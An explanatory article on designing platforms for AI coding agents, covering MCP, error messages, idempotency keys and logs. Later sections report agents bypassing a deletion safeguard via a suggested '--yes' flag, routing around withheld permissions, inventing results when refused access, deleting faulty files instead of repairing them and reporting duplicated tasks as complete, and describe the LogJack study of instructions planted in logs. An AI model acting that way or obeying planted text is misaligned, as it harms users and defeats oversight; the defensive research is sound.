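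An agent can avoid the shell by using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that publishes a service's operations as typed schemas. Any compatible harness can fetch the list, show it to the model and send the model's choice back to the server. To open a pull request on GitHub, the model selects `create_pull_request` and fills in its fields, instead of writing a `gh pr create --title` command based on what it learned about GitHub's tool in training.

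MCP's drawback is that a harness may resend the entire list of operations with each request, because language models keep nothing between requests. GitHub's server has 44 operations, so a task with 20 exchanges could send all 44 descriptions 20 times. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same six operations on a GitHub repository and checked the repository afterwards. In 13 comparisons that kept the harness and model fixed, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. They found no constant ratio to support the widely repeated estimate that MCP uses 35 times as many.

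The choice of harness made a larger and steadier difference. With the command line alone, median use ranged from 14,660 tokens in the leanest harness to 410,797 in Claude Code, although the second figure comes from only two completed runs. The two leanest harnesses can't use MCP, and they finished every run in the main experiment. How a harness delivers the list may matter too. The Hermes harness sent seven schemas and fetched other descriptions on demand, and its median MCP run used about a third as many tokens as runs in harnesses that sent all 44. Since only Hermes worked this way, other features of its design could explain the lower token use.

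MCP and the command line can also lead a model to different choices, even when they offer identical operations. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) tested six models in three simulated environments and sent every action through the same underlying software. One mid-sized model, Qwen3-14B, completed 56.7% of household tasks with commands and 20.1% with MCP. In a simulated online shop, it scored higher with MCP (64.4) than with commands (59.5). Scores for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest model overall, never differed by more than four points between the two interfaces.

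Developers of a platform with a mature command-line tool therefore have little reason to expect better results from adding an MCP server. The server is worthwhile for agents that have no shell, such as those inside a chat application. The style of the underlying API seems to matter even less. Microsoft compared three API styles with six models in 1,356 runs and found that style was unrelated to which agents succeeded.

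### Documentation in plain text

A documentation page on the web contains menus, scripts and layout code that use up tokens without explaining anything, so some publishers also offer the text as Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. Netlify does this for its article on measuring agent experience. A site can also publish an index for models, by convention in a file called llms.txt. The index on Microsoft's developer blog lists articles with a short summary of each, so an agent can choose one without opening them all.

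Publishers can use their server logs to find out whether agents read their pages. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined the web requests of nine coding agents and six AI assistants and found patterns that identify them. The paper also argues that writers should consider a page's length relative to the context window, but it leaves the effect on agents' success to future research.

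The text's accuracy probably matters more than its format. Microsoft found that when two pages of documentation disagree, agents often notice the contradiction and follow the wrong page anyway. Version numbers can also mislead them. By convention, a change in the first number means that an update may break existing code. Microsoft gave agents the same breaking update under two version numbers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked the update in all ten runs when it was labeled 2.0.0. With the 1.4.3 label, the model checked it in only two runs and often left the application broken.

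Some documentation now exists only for agents. Mistral's tool writes two files into every new project: `context.json`, which lists the project's parts, ports and commands, and `AGENTS.md`, which gives instructions such as what to run before testing a change to the database. The tool updates `context.json` as the project changes. Mistral reports "dramatically fewer mistakes" when agents read these files, but gives no figures. Poehnelt's Google Workspace tool comes with more than 100 skills, one for each API and others for common sequences of tasks.

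All this text takes up space in the same context window. Microsoft warns against packing everything about a product into one skill, and describes extensions that helped when a developer installed them alone but made results worse alongside 14 others. Microsoft's *How to measure AI agent extension effectiveness* (2026) points out that an agent might have produced the same code without a skill, so the only way to know whether the skill helped is to run the task with and without it. Hugging Face did this and found that its skill reduced the number of commands but not the number of tokens.

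### Settings in the same file as the code

Developers usually describe the machines they need in a separate configuration file, often written in YAML. Waskom and Storm (2025), in *Agents need good developer experience too*, argue that this separation causes mistakes because someone can change the program and forget to update the configuration to match. They write that agents struggle with this even more than people do, and often invent settings that don't exist.

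Waskom and Storm work at Modal, where customers write these settings in Python directly above the function they apply to. For example, the line `@app.function(image=image, gpu="h100")` requests a software image and an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. An agent that opens the file finds the program and its requirements together. Ordinary Python tools can list the permitted settings and catch some errors before anything runs.

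The argument is sensible, but Modal gives no measurements for it. A Microsoft paper on specialised programming languages supports part of it, reporting that when a language barely appears in a model's training data, the model borrows from similar languages or makes up keywords. But YAML and Kubernetes settings are very common in public code, so models may handle them better than one start-up's Python library. Modal's approach has the clearest advantage over an obscure configuration language, or over settings spread across many files. One drawback is that an agent with permission to edit the program can also rent a more expensive processor by changing one word.

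### Is agent experience a new discipline?

Waskom and Storm came to think that most of what Modal had done for people also helped agents, though they had at first worried that the two would need different designs. People and agents both work by trying something, looking at the result and correcting it, so both benefit from quick feedback, useful error messages and consistent examples. Clear names also help both. Modal used to call the setting that limited how many containers could run a function `concurrency_limit`. That name was confusing because a single container can also handle several requests at once, so Modal changed it to `max_containers`.

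Others want a sharper break. Netlify's agent experience site summarizes an argument by Daytona's Ivan Burazin under the title *Agent Experience Is the Only Experience That Matters*. Poehnelt holds that people need tools they can explore, while agents need predictable ones. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) call the change a paradigm shift in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*. They want software to consist of small operations with explicit inputs, outputs and side effects, and expect screens to become secondary, used mainly for supervision and exceptions. But they concede that many systems will have to serve both people and agents.

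Modal is right about the substance of an interface, meaning which operations it offers, what they are called, and how well the examples explain them. Hugging Face's largest savings came from commands that replace a long series of API requests, and a person would choose those commands for the same reason. Mistral found that a change made for agents can also help people. Its tool used to read settings from the user's current folder, which confused agents that started in a different one. Mistral let callers name the folder, which also made the tool easier for people to use in scripts.

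The advocates of separate design are right about presentation, because colour and tables that fit the window help people but get in an agent's way. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely make. Poehnelt's tool rejects file paths that lead out of the working folder, invisible characters, and identifiers with pieces of a web address attached, because models produce all of these. A tool designed only to catch human typing errors could let them through.

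One set of commands can serve both people and agents if it has two output formats, as `hf` does. A developer of the build tool Nx recommends the same compromise on juri.dev, detecting agents and adapting the output for them without changing the commands. Agents are also getting better at using existing interfaces. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) reports that success on WebArena, a test of operating ordinary websites, rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with about 78% for people. The paper adds that working through a website is still less efficient than calling an API. Agents therefore need a dedicated interface less often to use a service at all, and more often to save money and avoid errors.

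Testing may be the strongest reason to call design for agents a new discipline. A company can run an agent a hundred times with different help texts and no memory of earlier attempts, which it can't do with human developers. Netlify and the login company Auth0 are among those building a shared benchmark, AXIS, to make such tests routine. Microsoft's experiment with JSON shows why they are useful. The advice it tested was reasonable and came from someone who had built a tool for agents, but in that setting it raised costs for every model.

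## How should a platform report errors to a model?

A person who gets a confusing error message can search the web, ask a colleague or open the dashboard, but an agent may have only the text of the message. Waskom and Storm argue that error messages therefore matter even more to agents than to people. An error message arrives just when the agent needs it, and a few precise lines use much less of the context window than pages of documentation loaded in advance.

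The wording of an error matters mainly for failures that the agent can't see in its own request. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, made tool calls fail in 168 simulated tasks and gave five OpenAI models different error texts. When the failed call lacked a required field or used the wrong unit, the models recovered about equally often whether the error explained the problem or contained only "Operation failed." The wording mattered a great deal when a login had expired, a permission was missing or the service had reached a rate limit.

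### An out-of-memory error in three versions

A useful error has five parts: a stable code software can recognise even if the wording changes, the cause, the state the failure left behind, whether a retry is safe, and the next command. Services rarely provide all of them in a form that software can read. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) caused 21 failures on ten MCP servers. In 18 cases, machine-readable fields showed that something had failed, but they never gave a specific cause, a repair that software could carry out, or a limit on repeating the call. The free text often gave more detail about the cause.

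Suppose a training job runs out of memory on its graphics processors, or GPUs. The shortest possible report is `exit code 1`. Python returns this code for almost any uncaught error, so the agent can infer that the program failed but not why. It might rerun the job in case the problem was temporary, and waste GPU time on a second failure.

A stack trace lists the function calls in progress when the program crashed. A job on eight GPUs may print eight traces, hundreds of lines in all, each with a line such as `CUDA out of memory. Tried to allocate 6.00 GiB` near the end. A capable model can work out the cause from that line and decide to process fewer examples at a time. But it can't tell from the trace whether the platform is still charging for the machines or whether any training progress was saved. If the harness shortens the output to save tokens, it may also cut the line that identifies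 the cause.

A structured error could look like this:

```
code:   GPU_OUT_OF_MEMORY
cause:  The script requested 6 GB; 2 GB of 80 GB were free.
state:  Job 418 has stopped. Billing has ended.
        Last checkpoint: step 4000.
retry:  Safe, but the same settings will fail again.
next:   jobs run train.py --batch-size 16 --resume 418/4000
```

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the partly trained model, so the agent can continue from step 4000 instead of starting over. The `retry` line matters because different failures need different responses. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026), an agent should repeat the call after a temporary failure, change a faulty request, and stop and tell the user about a failure it can't fix. The paper gives no advice for ambiguous errors such as a missing file, because the right response depends on the task.

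The platform should leave out any detail it can't determine, which may include the batch size if that is set inside the script. It should also be careful about which fix it suggests. Renting a larger GPU would solve the memory problem too, but at a higher price that nobody has agreed to pay.

### Which details help an agent recover?

An error message helps a model much more if it lists valid alternatives than if it only identifies the mistake. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026), two small models planned moves in 50 text-adventure games, with up to four attempts at each. With a plain rejection, the models won 28% and 16% of the games. Adding the invalid move and its location raised this only to 36% and 18%. When the error also listed valid moves, they won 72% and 58%. The same information in prose worked almost as well as in JSON, so the content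 mattered much more than the format.

Suggestions only help if the agent can follow them. Xu and Wu gave their models access to a service's tools but no terminal, browser or clock. This table shows how often the models recovered, on average, from failures outside their own request:

| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and a step worded for people | Cause and the tool to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
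| Expired login | 61% | 82% | 45% | 84% |
| Rate limit | 59% | 5% | 6% | 88% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 28% | 53% |

For the expired login, the error message suggested a terminal command, a step worded for people. Most of the agents that failed to recover stopped there, although they had a login tool that would have worked. GPT-6 Astra, the largest model tested, recovered 75% of the time when the error gave only the cause, but 6% of the time when it also gave the command. Such advice is common. In the source code of 150 popular MCP servers, Xu and Wu found 67 credential errors that suggested a next step, and 62 of those steps required a terminal, a configuration change or a web page. Recovery rose back to 82% when another model deleted the suggestion before the agent read the error.

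The result in the rate-limit row is partly an artifact of the experiment. The message "Operation failed." did better than a message giving the true cause because it led agents to retry, and in the simulation a retry always worked immediately. On a real platform, the retry might well hit the limit again.

Advice can also make agents give up too early. Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, injected faults while agents worked in a private installation of GitLab, a code-hosting service. Some agents then received specific recovery advice, and others a neutral reminder that they could take another turn. The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate from 65.7% to 57.4% and made no clear difference for two other models. In all 20 cases where GPT-4o mini succeeded with the reminder but failed with the advice, it had met a rate limit of one or five seconds and stopped without calling another tool. The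 reason may have been the advice's instruction to report the task as incomplete if a required step stayed blocked. With a later version that also included which operations had actually run, agents reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 with neutral feedback. This supports including in the error which operations ran.

An agent can also get rid of an error without solving the problem. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested reports that located each fault in the code and stated what the repair should achieve. These reports raised the repair rates of three coding agents by 43 to 48 percentage points, but the agents sometimes deleted the faulty file instead of repairing it. With a check for deletions turned off, one agent did this in 29 of 125 runs, up from 2. In the training example, an agent could make the memory error disappear by discarding the longest emails.

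### How a retry starts a second job

A timeout is harder to report than a crash, because the sender doesn't know whether the request worked. Suppose an agent wants to train a model on eight GPUs for ten hours, at $3 per GPU-hour:

1. The agent sends the request, and the platform starts the job.
2. The connection drops before the reply arrives, so the harness reports a timeout.
3. The agent sends the same request again. The platform treats it as new and starts a second job.
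4. Both jobs run for ten hours. The bill is $480 instead of $240.

The agent has received an identifier only for the second job, so it may never notice the first.

An idempotency key prevents this. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Before the first attempt, the agent or its harness creates a unique label, such as `email-model-7f3a`, and sends it with the request. The platform stores the label with the job. If a second request arrives with the same label, the platform returns the existing job's identifier instead of starting another job.

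A careful agent could instead list its running jobs before it tries again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this kind of check with nine models and simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and other tasks. When a request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models created duplicates in 0.5% of cases, because they checked first. But when the original request was still on its way, they created duplicates in 56% of cases. The check found nothing, the agent repeated the request, and then the original took effect too. Better reasoning can't fully solve this, because a lost request and a delayed one look the same until the delayed one arrives.

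In a test of four models, offering idempotency keys on every operation cut the duplicate rate for delayed requests from 61% to 9%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. Agents rarely knew they had created a duplicate, and they reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with one.

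It is therefore safer for the harness to manage the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes calculating it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the current time period, so the harness can recreate the key without storing it. But a retry just after the period ends would get a new key, and two identical jobs that the agent intended within one period would be treated as one. The harness can avoid both problems by creating a key for each intended job and keeping it until the platform confirms the job.

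The error should also show the agent the key it needs and no others. In *RetryBench* (2026), Liu, Liu and Lu told models that a call had timed out and that reusing its original key was safe. GPT-5.6 Luna reused it in all 40 trials. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the correct key in only 10. Two other GPT-5.6 models always used the correct key.

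Some platforms make repetition safe without keys. With the `--exist-ok` option, Hugging Face's command for creating a repository does nothing if the repository already exists. This works because each repository has a unique name. But two identical training jobs may both be intentional, so a platform can't assume that the second is a mistake. For customer-support agents at the digital bank Nubank, every tool that takes an action must be safe to call again, because models may retry (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, 2026).

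### Waiting times and partial failure

An error caused by a rate limit should include the number of seconds to wait and the call to repeat. In Xu and Wu's rate-limit test, the step worded for people was "Wait before retrying," which includes neither. If the platform doesn't know how long the problem will last, a common approach is to double the wait after each failure, such as from 1 second to 2, 4 and 8. Adding a small random delay keeps a hundred agents from all retrying at once.

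An agent without a clock can't wait before retrying a request, so its harness can do this instead. Retrying is safe after a rate-limit error, because the platform rejects the request before acting on it, but risky after a timeout, because the platform may have already carried the request out. When Li added software that also retried timeouts and server errors automatically, the share of tasks in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The software created the duplicates before the model saw a result.

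Waiting before checking can settle an unclear timeout, but only if the platform guarantees a limit on how long a request can stay in progress. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes worked in 99% of Li's episodes. With delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, even waiting an hour worked in only 84%, and the average episode took 50 minutes. Offering keys worked in 92% of episodes, and the average episode took less than a minute.

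Partial failure needs a more detailed report. Suppose an agent asks for 20 jobs and the platform starts 12 before something breaks. If the error is just "Request failed", the agent may submit all 20 again and end up with 32. The error should list the 12 jobs that started and the eight that didn't. A key for the whole batch is better, since the platform can then continue with the thirteenth job. In Li's tests of interrupted batches, agents created duplicates in 25% of cases without keys and in none with them.

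### Previews and the Agent-First Tool API

A preview, or dry run, shows what a command would do without doing it. Hugging Face offers one for commands that transfer data. The agent tool from HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, includes one for every command that changes data and keeps a local log of destructive operations. For the training job, a preview could show the eight GPUs and the expected cost of $240.

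An agent can skip a preview, and prices or files may change between the preview and the real command. A platform could deal with both problems by issuing a short-lived code with each preview, requiring that code for the real command, and refusing the command if anything important has changed since the preview.

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) makes the preview one of six operations. To create a maintenance ticket for "the downtown branch", for example, an agent searches for matching branches and resolves any ambiguity between them. It then previews the ticket, executes the request, and verifies that the stored ticket matches the intended one. The sixth operation, recovery, returns the cause of a failure, possible alternatives and a suggestion.

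Every response has the same format. It shows whether the call succeeded and whether it needs confirmation, and includes an answer in plain language, links to the affected records, a confidence score from 0 to 1, supporting evidence and suggested next actions. Pan and Hou built 85 such tools for a company system that manages work orders. They compared the design with a conventional API on 50 tasks:

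| | Conventional API | Agent-First API |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 32 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Errors from invented identifiers | 14 | 2 |
| Successful recoveries from errors | 2 of 16 | 8 of 11 |
| Average time | 3.1 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| Average tokens | 1,840 | 2,520 |

The gain in success is large, but the test used one mid-range model and the inventors' own system. It also changed everything at once, so it can't show which parts helped. Searching by name may account for most of the gain, because the agent no longer had to supply identifiers it didn't know. Only five of the 85 tools offer all six operations, and 38 offer only search. The paper's token and time figures are also inconsistent. One passage reports a net saving of 680 tokens and 1.3 seconds per task, but in the comparison the new design used 680 more tokens and took 1.5 seconds longer.

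### When the error contains the way past a safeguard

If an agent tries to delete a repository with Hugging Face's command-line tool, the tool blocks the deletion and returns an error. The error names the repository, warns that deletion is permanent and ends with "Use --yes to skip confirmation." The message is clear and the suggested step works, but it also shows the agent how to get past a safeguard without asking anyone. In Xu and Wu's experiments, agents generally carried out a suggested step when they had the tool for it, so many would probably add the flag.

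The refusal still prevents some accidents. The agent sees the repository's full name and may notice that its script has filled in the wrong one. A harness that automatically retries failed commands won't delete anything, because the retry still lacks the flag. The flag also makes the dangerous form of the command easy to recognise, so the harness can block it or hold it for a person's approval.

Requiring a confirmation flag such as `--yes` does little to stop an agent that has misunderstood its task. A person who is asked "Are you sure?" can catch the agent's mistake, but an agent that answers the question itself will usually rely on the same mistaken belief that led to the first command. The flag also won't stop an agent that is following malicious instructions hidden in a file. An agent that has learned to add `--yes` every time will never receive the warning.

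Better wording could help a little, such as an instruction to add the flag only if the user requested this particular deletion. Requiring the repository's name instead of `--yes` would make the agent state its target again. But an independent check has to come from outside the agent, for example through a code that the platform sends to the repository's owner. The instruction to run `hf auth login` in Hugging Face's login error is less of a concern because a person still has to approve the login.

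### Refusals of permission

When an agent lacks a permission, stopping is usually correct. Xu and Wu counted stopping as a failure because the agent in their simulation could restore the permission by logging in again. On a real platform, a permission is often missing because somebody decided not to grant it, and a high recovery rate could mean that agents are getting around that decision.

But stopping silently or covering up the failure doesn't help the user either. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks that required data from a service that refused access, and ran each task with two open models. With the ordinary error, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs with the smaller model and 50% with the larger one. It wrote a file of invented results in 33% and 50% of runs, respectively. The researchers then added a note saying that retrying or changing the request wouldn't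 help, and that the agent should tell the user what had happened. With the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing. This was a small test with older models, but the note takes almost no effort to add.

A refusal should also identify who can grant access, so that the agent can tell the user. For example, the message could read, "This credential cannot start jobs in project Atlas. A project owner can grant permission. Retrying will not help. Tell the user." A role is usually better than a personal name, which may be out of date or private.

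When somebody has withheld access on purpose, the error shouldn't suggest another route to the same result, because agents tend to take the alternatives they are given. When a tool failed without an obvious error, *Outcome Monitors* (2026) added a notice to the result listing other tools that could do the job. Agents switched to a listed tool after 48.6% of the notices and stopped after only 3.9%. Such suggestions are useful when a tool is broken, but they can also lead an agent around a restriction. HubSpot's tool normally limits an agent to its user's permissions, but it also accepts a service key that has broader powers and is required for most deletions. If the error for a refused deletion recommended the service key, an agent that could find one might use it, and HubSpot warns that actions taken with that key leave no audit trail for individual users.

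## How should logs and job progress reach a model?

A person can follow a long job by letting new lines scroll past in a terminal, glancing at a progress bar, or opening a dashboard with charts of speed, memory and errors. These displays suit people, who ignore most of what is on the screen and can look away at any time.

An agent usually receives a command's output only when the command ends, so a stream that never ends blocks the tool call until the harness cuts it off. The model also has to process every line it receives. A terminal redraws a progress bar on a single line, but a harness that captures the output may record each redraw as new text, which gives the model hundreds of nearly identical bars. An agent that reads a dashboard's charts has to estimate numbers that the platform stores exactly.

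### How Modal changed its log command

Modal's guide for language models describes `modal app logs` as streaming an app's logs until the user presses Ctrl+C, which many agents cannot do. According to the *Python SDK Release Notes* (2026), Modal changed the command in version 1.4.0, on 25 March 2026, to make logs "more accessible to coding agents". It now prints the latest 100 entries and exits, and streams only if the caller adds `--follow`. An agent can also request a period, such as the last two hours with `--since 2h`, search for a word, or limit the output to one container. Later releases added log functions to the SDK, along with commands for summary statistics and performance measurements.

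An undated copy of Modal's guide still contains the Ctrl+C instruction. An agent that follows it with the new tool still gets 100 entries and can carry on. The opposite mismatch is worse, because if an agent expects the command to exit but the machine has version 1.3, the command hangs. At the guide's old address, Modal now documents `modal skills`, which installs guidance for agents and keeps it up to date.

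Other platforms set different limits. Railway, a hosting company, streams logs in a terminal unless the caller asks for a set number of lines or a time range. The data company Snowflake returns 500 lines by default and caps the output at 100 KB, according to its *snow app events*. That cap still allows about 25,000 tokens, at four characters per token. A tool for Modal described in Glama's *get modal app logs* lets an agent follow a live stream for 30 seconds by default, then cuts it off and returns what has arrived.

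### What each method costs

Suppose a training run takes 10,000 steps over ten hours and prints a line of 25 tokens after each step. The full log is 250,000 tokens. If a program condenses every 500 steps into a summary of 60 tokens, the agent receives 20 summaries totaling 1,200 tokens, less than 0.5% of the full log.

| Method | Delay | Tokens in this example | What the agent can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
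| Full stream | Seconds, if the harness passes on output while the command runs | 250,000 | Nothing at first, but early lines may drop out of the context window |
| All new lines, every 30 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 250,000, in 20 portions | Nothing, but news arrives late |
| Latest 100 lines, every 30 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 50,000 | 80% of the lines |
| Search for errors, every 30 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | Very few if nothing matches | Problems described in other words |
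| Summary of every 500 steps | Up to 30 minutes | 1,200 | Brief events within the 500 steps |
| Notification when the job ends or crosses a threshold | Seconds | About 60 per message | Anything that no rule covers |

The platform needs a cursor, which marks the last line the agent has read, so that it can return only new lines. Without one, an agent that requests the latest 100 lines every two minutes would get about 67 it had already seen, because this job prints only 33 lines in that time. A position in the log is a safer cursor than a time. Snowflake's historical logs, for example, show new lines after a short delay, so an agent that asks for everything since its last request could miss lines that arrive late.

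An agent uses no tokens while it waits for a notification, but its harness must be able to wake it later. A job that freezes never finishes or prints an error, so the platform should also notify the agent if, say, ten minutes pass without a new step.

Agents are poor at noticing such delays. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler. The model could not tell time and, left alone, would spend hours running tests instead of making progress. Carlini made the test program print progress only occasionally and added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests.

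For most long jobs, the platform should probably notify the model when the job finishes, fails or stalls, send a few summaries in between, and keep a searchable copy of the full log.

### What a summary hides

The loss is a measure of a model's error during training. Suppose it stays at 2.10 for 495 steps and jumps to 9.00 for the other five. The average over the 500 steps is 2.17, which looks normal. The spike may be harmless, but it can also come from corrupted data or a faulty processor, and the agent would have no reason to investigate. Adding the maximum and the step where it occurred solves this particular problem:

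```
steps 4001-4500 of 10000; 4.5 h elapsed, 5.5 h left
loss: mean 2.17, max 9.00 at step 4312
GPU memory: peak 71 of 80 GB; errors: 0
```

The agent can then request the 20 lines around step 4312, which take up only 500 tokens. But whoever designs the summary has to guess which measurements will matter.

In AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, an agent repeatedly edits a training script, runs it for five minutes, and keeps the change if the result improves. According to Data Science Dojo's *karpathy autoresearch explained*, all the output goes to a log file, from which the agent extracts only the validation score and peak memory use. Such a short summary suits short experiments that aim to improve one score.

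An O'Reilly article describes a similar setup in which an agent ran 40 experiments overnight, reduced the validation loss by 5.9%, and cut memory use from 44 GB to 17 GB. But the agent also spent four hours chasing a bug introduced by a linter, a program that checks code and can rewrite it automatically. The agent never reported the problem. The article's author discovered it only after noticing that the numbers had stopped improving and reading the logs.

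### Keeping the full log searchable

Carlini recommends printing a few lines at most and writing everything important to a file. Each error should have the word ERROR and its cause on the same line, so that a simple text search for ERROR also returns the cause. A program should also calculate totals in advance, so the model doesn't have to read hundreds of results to count the failures.

A detached job suits this approach because the command that starts it ends immediately. Hugging Face returns the job's identifier and the exact command for reading its logs, as in the earlier training example. The agent should save both to a file, since its session may end before the job does. Each of Carlini's agents started in a new container with no memory of earlier sessions and relied on progress files that previous agents had updated. Older logs may also become unavailable on the platform. Modal, for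 example, limits how far back customers can read logs, depending on their plan.

Shared formats help when a failure involves several services. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for logs, measurements and traces, which are records of a request's path through a system. An OpenTelemetry log record can include the time, a severity level, the message and an identifier for the request. An agent can use these fields to select only the errors, or to follow one failed request from service to service, without learning a new layout for each. But if the platform passes every field of every record to the model, the agent may use more tokens than it would with plain text.

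### Can agents find the cause of a failure?

Akshat Bubna, Modal's CTO, told Latent Space that models now write Modal code surprisingly well but sometimes struggle to use its monitoring tools without the right guidance. When something fails, they have trouble working out from the logs what to change. Modal has built a skill to help with this and is developing a benchmark of harder tasks.

A single fault can cause thousands of other errors, which makes the original error hard to find. If one GPU stops responding, every process that was waiting for it may report a timeout. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a binary search for the first real error. A language model classifies a message in the middle of the log as normal or as an error. The search continues in the second half if the message is normal, and in the first half if it is an error.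 A log of 10,000 lines needs about 14 checks. The method relies on normal messages coming before errors, so a harmless error near the start could mislead it.

For *Cloud-OpsBench*, a broader test of diagnosis, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) caused 754 faults in two demonstration applications and recorded the diagnostic tools' output so that every model could investigate the same incidents. In one case, a ticket-booking application can't take payments. The agent has to find the services that the payment service depends on, choose the order service from these, and read its logs, which show that a database is rejecting writes.

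On average, eleven models identified both the faulty component and the type of fault in 59% of cases for one application and 49% for the other. The best scores were 78% and 68%. In about 30% of all cases, GPT-5 gave the right answer without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it. An agent that acts without that evidence could restart the wrong database, even if it has guessed correctly before.

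*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analyzed 5,000 investigations and found that in the failed ones, agents often moved away from the affected services, or retrieved the decisive evidence but didn't use it. More log access would not fix the second problem. A prototype designed to address these mistakes improved accuracy in all 14 configurations tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Much of the weakness therefore seems to lie in how agents investigate.

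Long logs add to the difficulty. *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tested 14 models on summarizing 90 incidents from logs that averaged 56,000 entries, which would be 1.4 million tokens at 25 tokens per entry. The best models reconstructed the overall story well but were weaker at tracing how the incident developed and supporting their claims with evidence. They were also slow and expensive. The researchers work at Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. They generated synthetic logs from real incident reports and used another model to grade the summaries.

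Operators of large training systems still involve people in diagnosing failures. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a monitoring system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, where engineers confirm the cause of a failure. In early trials, agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few minutes. In *Plumbline* (2026), an agent reads the records written by each process in a failed training job, then chooses the test that needs the fewest resources and could rule out its current explanation. For example, it might run a single operation on an ordinary processor instead of rerunning the job on the full cluster. If the agent runs out of explanations it can test with one job, a human reviewer decides what to do next.

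### Secrets and other people's data

Programs often log more than their developers intended. A script that crashes may print all its settings, including a database password. In the earlier example of sorting customer emails, an error message might include the full email that caused it. If an agent reads that log, the text enters the model's context and often the harness's saved transcript. The agent might then paste it into a public bug report. Shah's *LogJack*, discussed below, cites an attack called Log-To-Leak, in which planted instructions make an agent leak private data through a logging tool.

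The safest solution is to keep secrets out of logs. A platform can also remove known types of credentials before it stores or displays a line, but this filtering misses passwords in unusual formats and can't reliably recognize a private sentence in an email. Limiting who may read logs also matters, and a later section covers this.

For records of long agent runs, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, labels and hashes, with pointers to the full content, because storing everything is expensive. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and identical values have the same code. An agent can therefore see that the same customer appears in two errors without seeing the customer's name. Unless the calculation also uses a secret key, hashes protect some data poorly, such as phone numbers, because anyone can calculate the hashes of all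 possible numbers and look for a match.

### Instructions planted in logs

Outsiders can often write text into a company's logs without breaking in. If someone types nonsense into a web form and the application crashes, the logged error message may include what they typed. An agent that reads the log could mistake that text for an instruction. Eye Security found such a weakness in OpenClaw, an AI agent that reads its own logs to solve problems. OpenClaw logged parts of incoming web requests word for word, so an attacker could write to the logs of any copy reachable from the internet. In Eye Security's controlled test, the agent noticed the planted text and raised an alert. OpenClaw's developers fixed the weakness before Eye Security published its report.

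*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often agents obey such text. The study placed 32 attacks in realistic cloud logs and error reports. One entry reported a permission error, cited an invented company procedure, and gave a command that would greatly expand a production account's privileges. Eight models investigated each log five times, with tools for reading data and running commands. The harness intercepted the commands, so none took effect.

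| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran it when told only to investigate | Ran any dangerous command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% |

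The first and last columns come from trials in which the agent was free to fix problems. Telling the agent to investigate without fixing anything helped most models a great deal, but Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of trials.

Recognizing an attack did not always prevent harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the planted text in 71.9% of trials and never ran the planted command, but it ran dangerous commands of its own in 19.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command, then ran the rest and changed a production setting. The attack's disguise also affected whether it worked. GPT-4o resisted a crude attack labelled "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" all five times, but obeyed the one with the invented procedure all five times.

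Models sometimes ran dangerous commands even without an attacker. On ten ordinary logs, Llama did so in 44% of trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%. Some of these logs were reports of resolved incidents that included the commands used at the time, and an agent that repeats an old repair can cause damage.

The test dates from April 2026, and newer models have since replaced most of those it covered. Shah also wrote the attacks by hand and did not test commercial debugging agents. For these reasons, the exact rates are a poor guide to current products. But the rates differed widely between models, so a platform can't assume its customers' agents will resist such attacks.

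Commercial filters provided almost no protection. Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 attacks and Google's detected none, although both detected the same text when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of tool calls.

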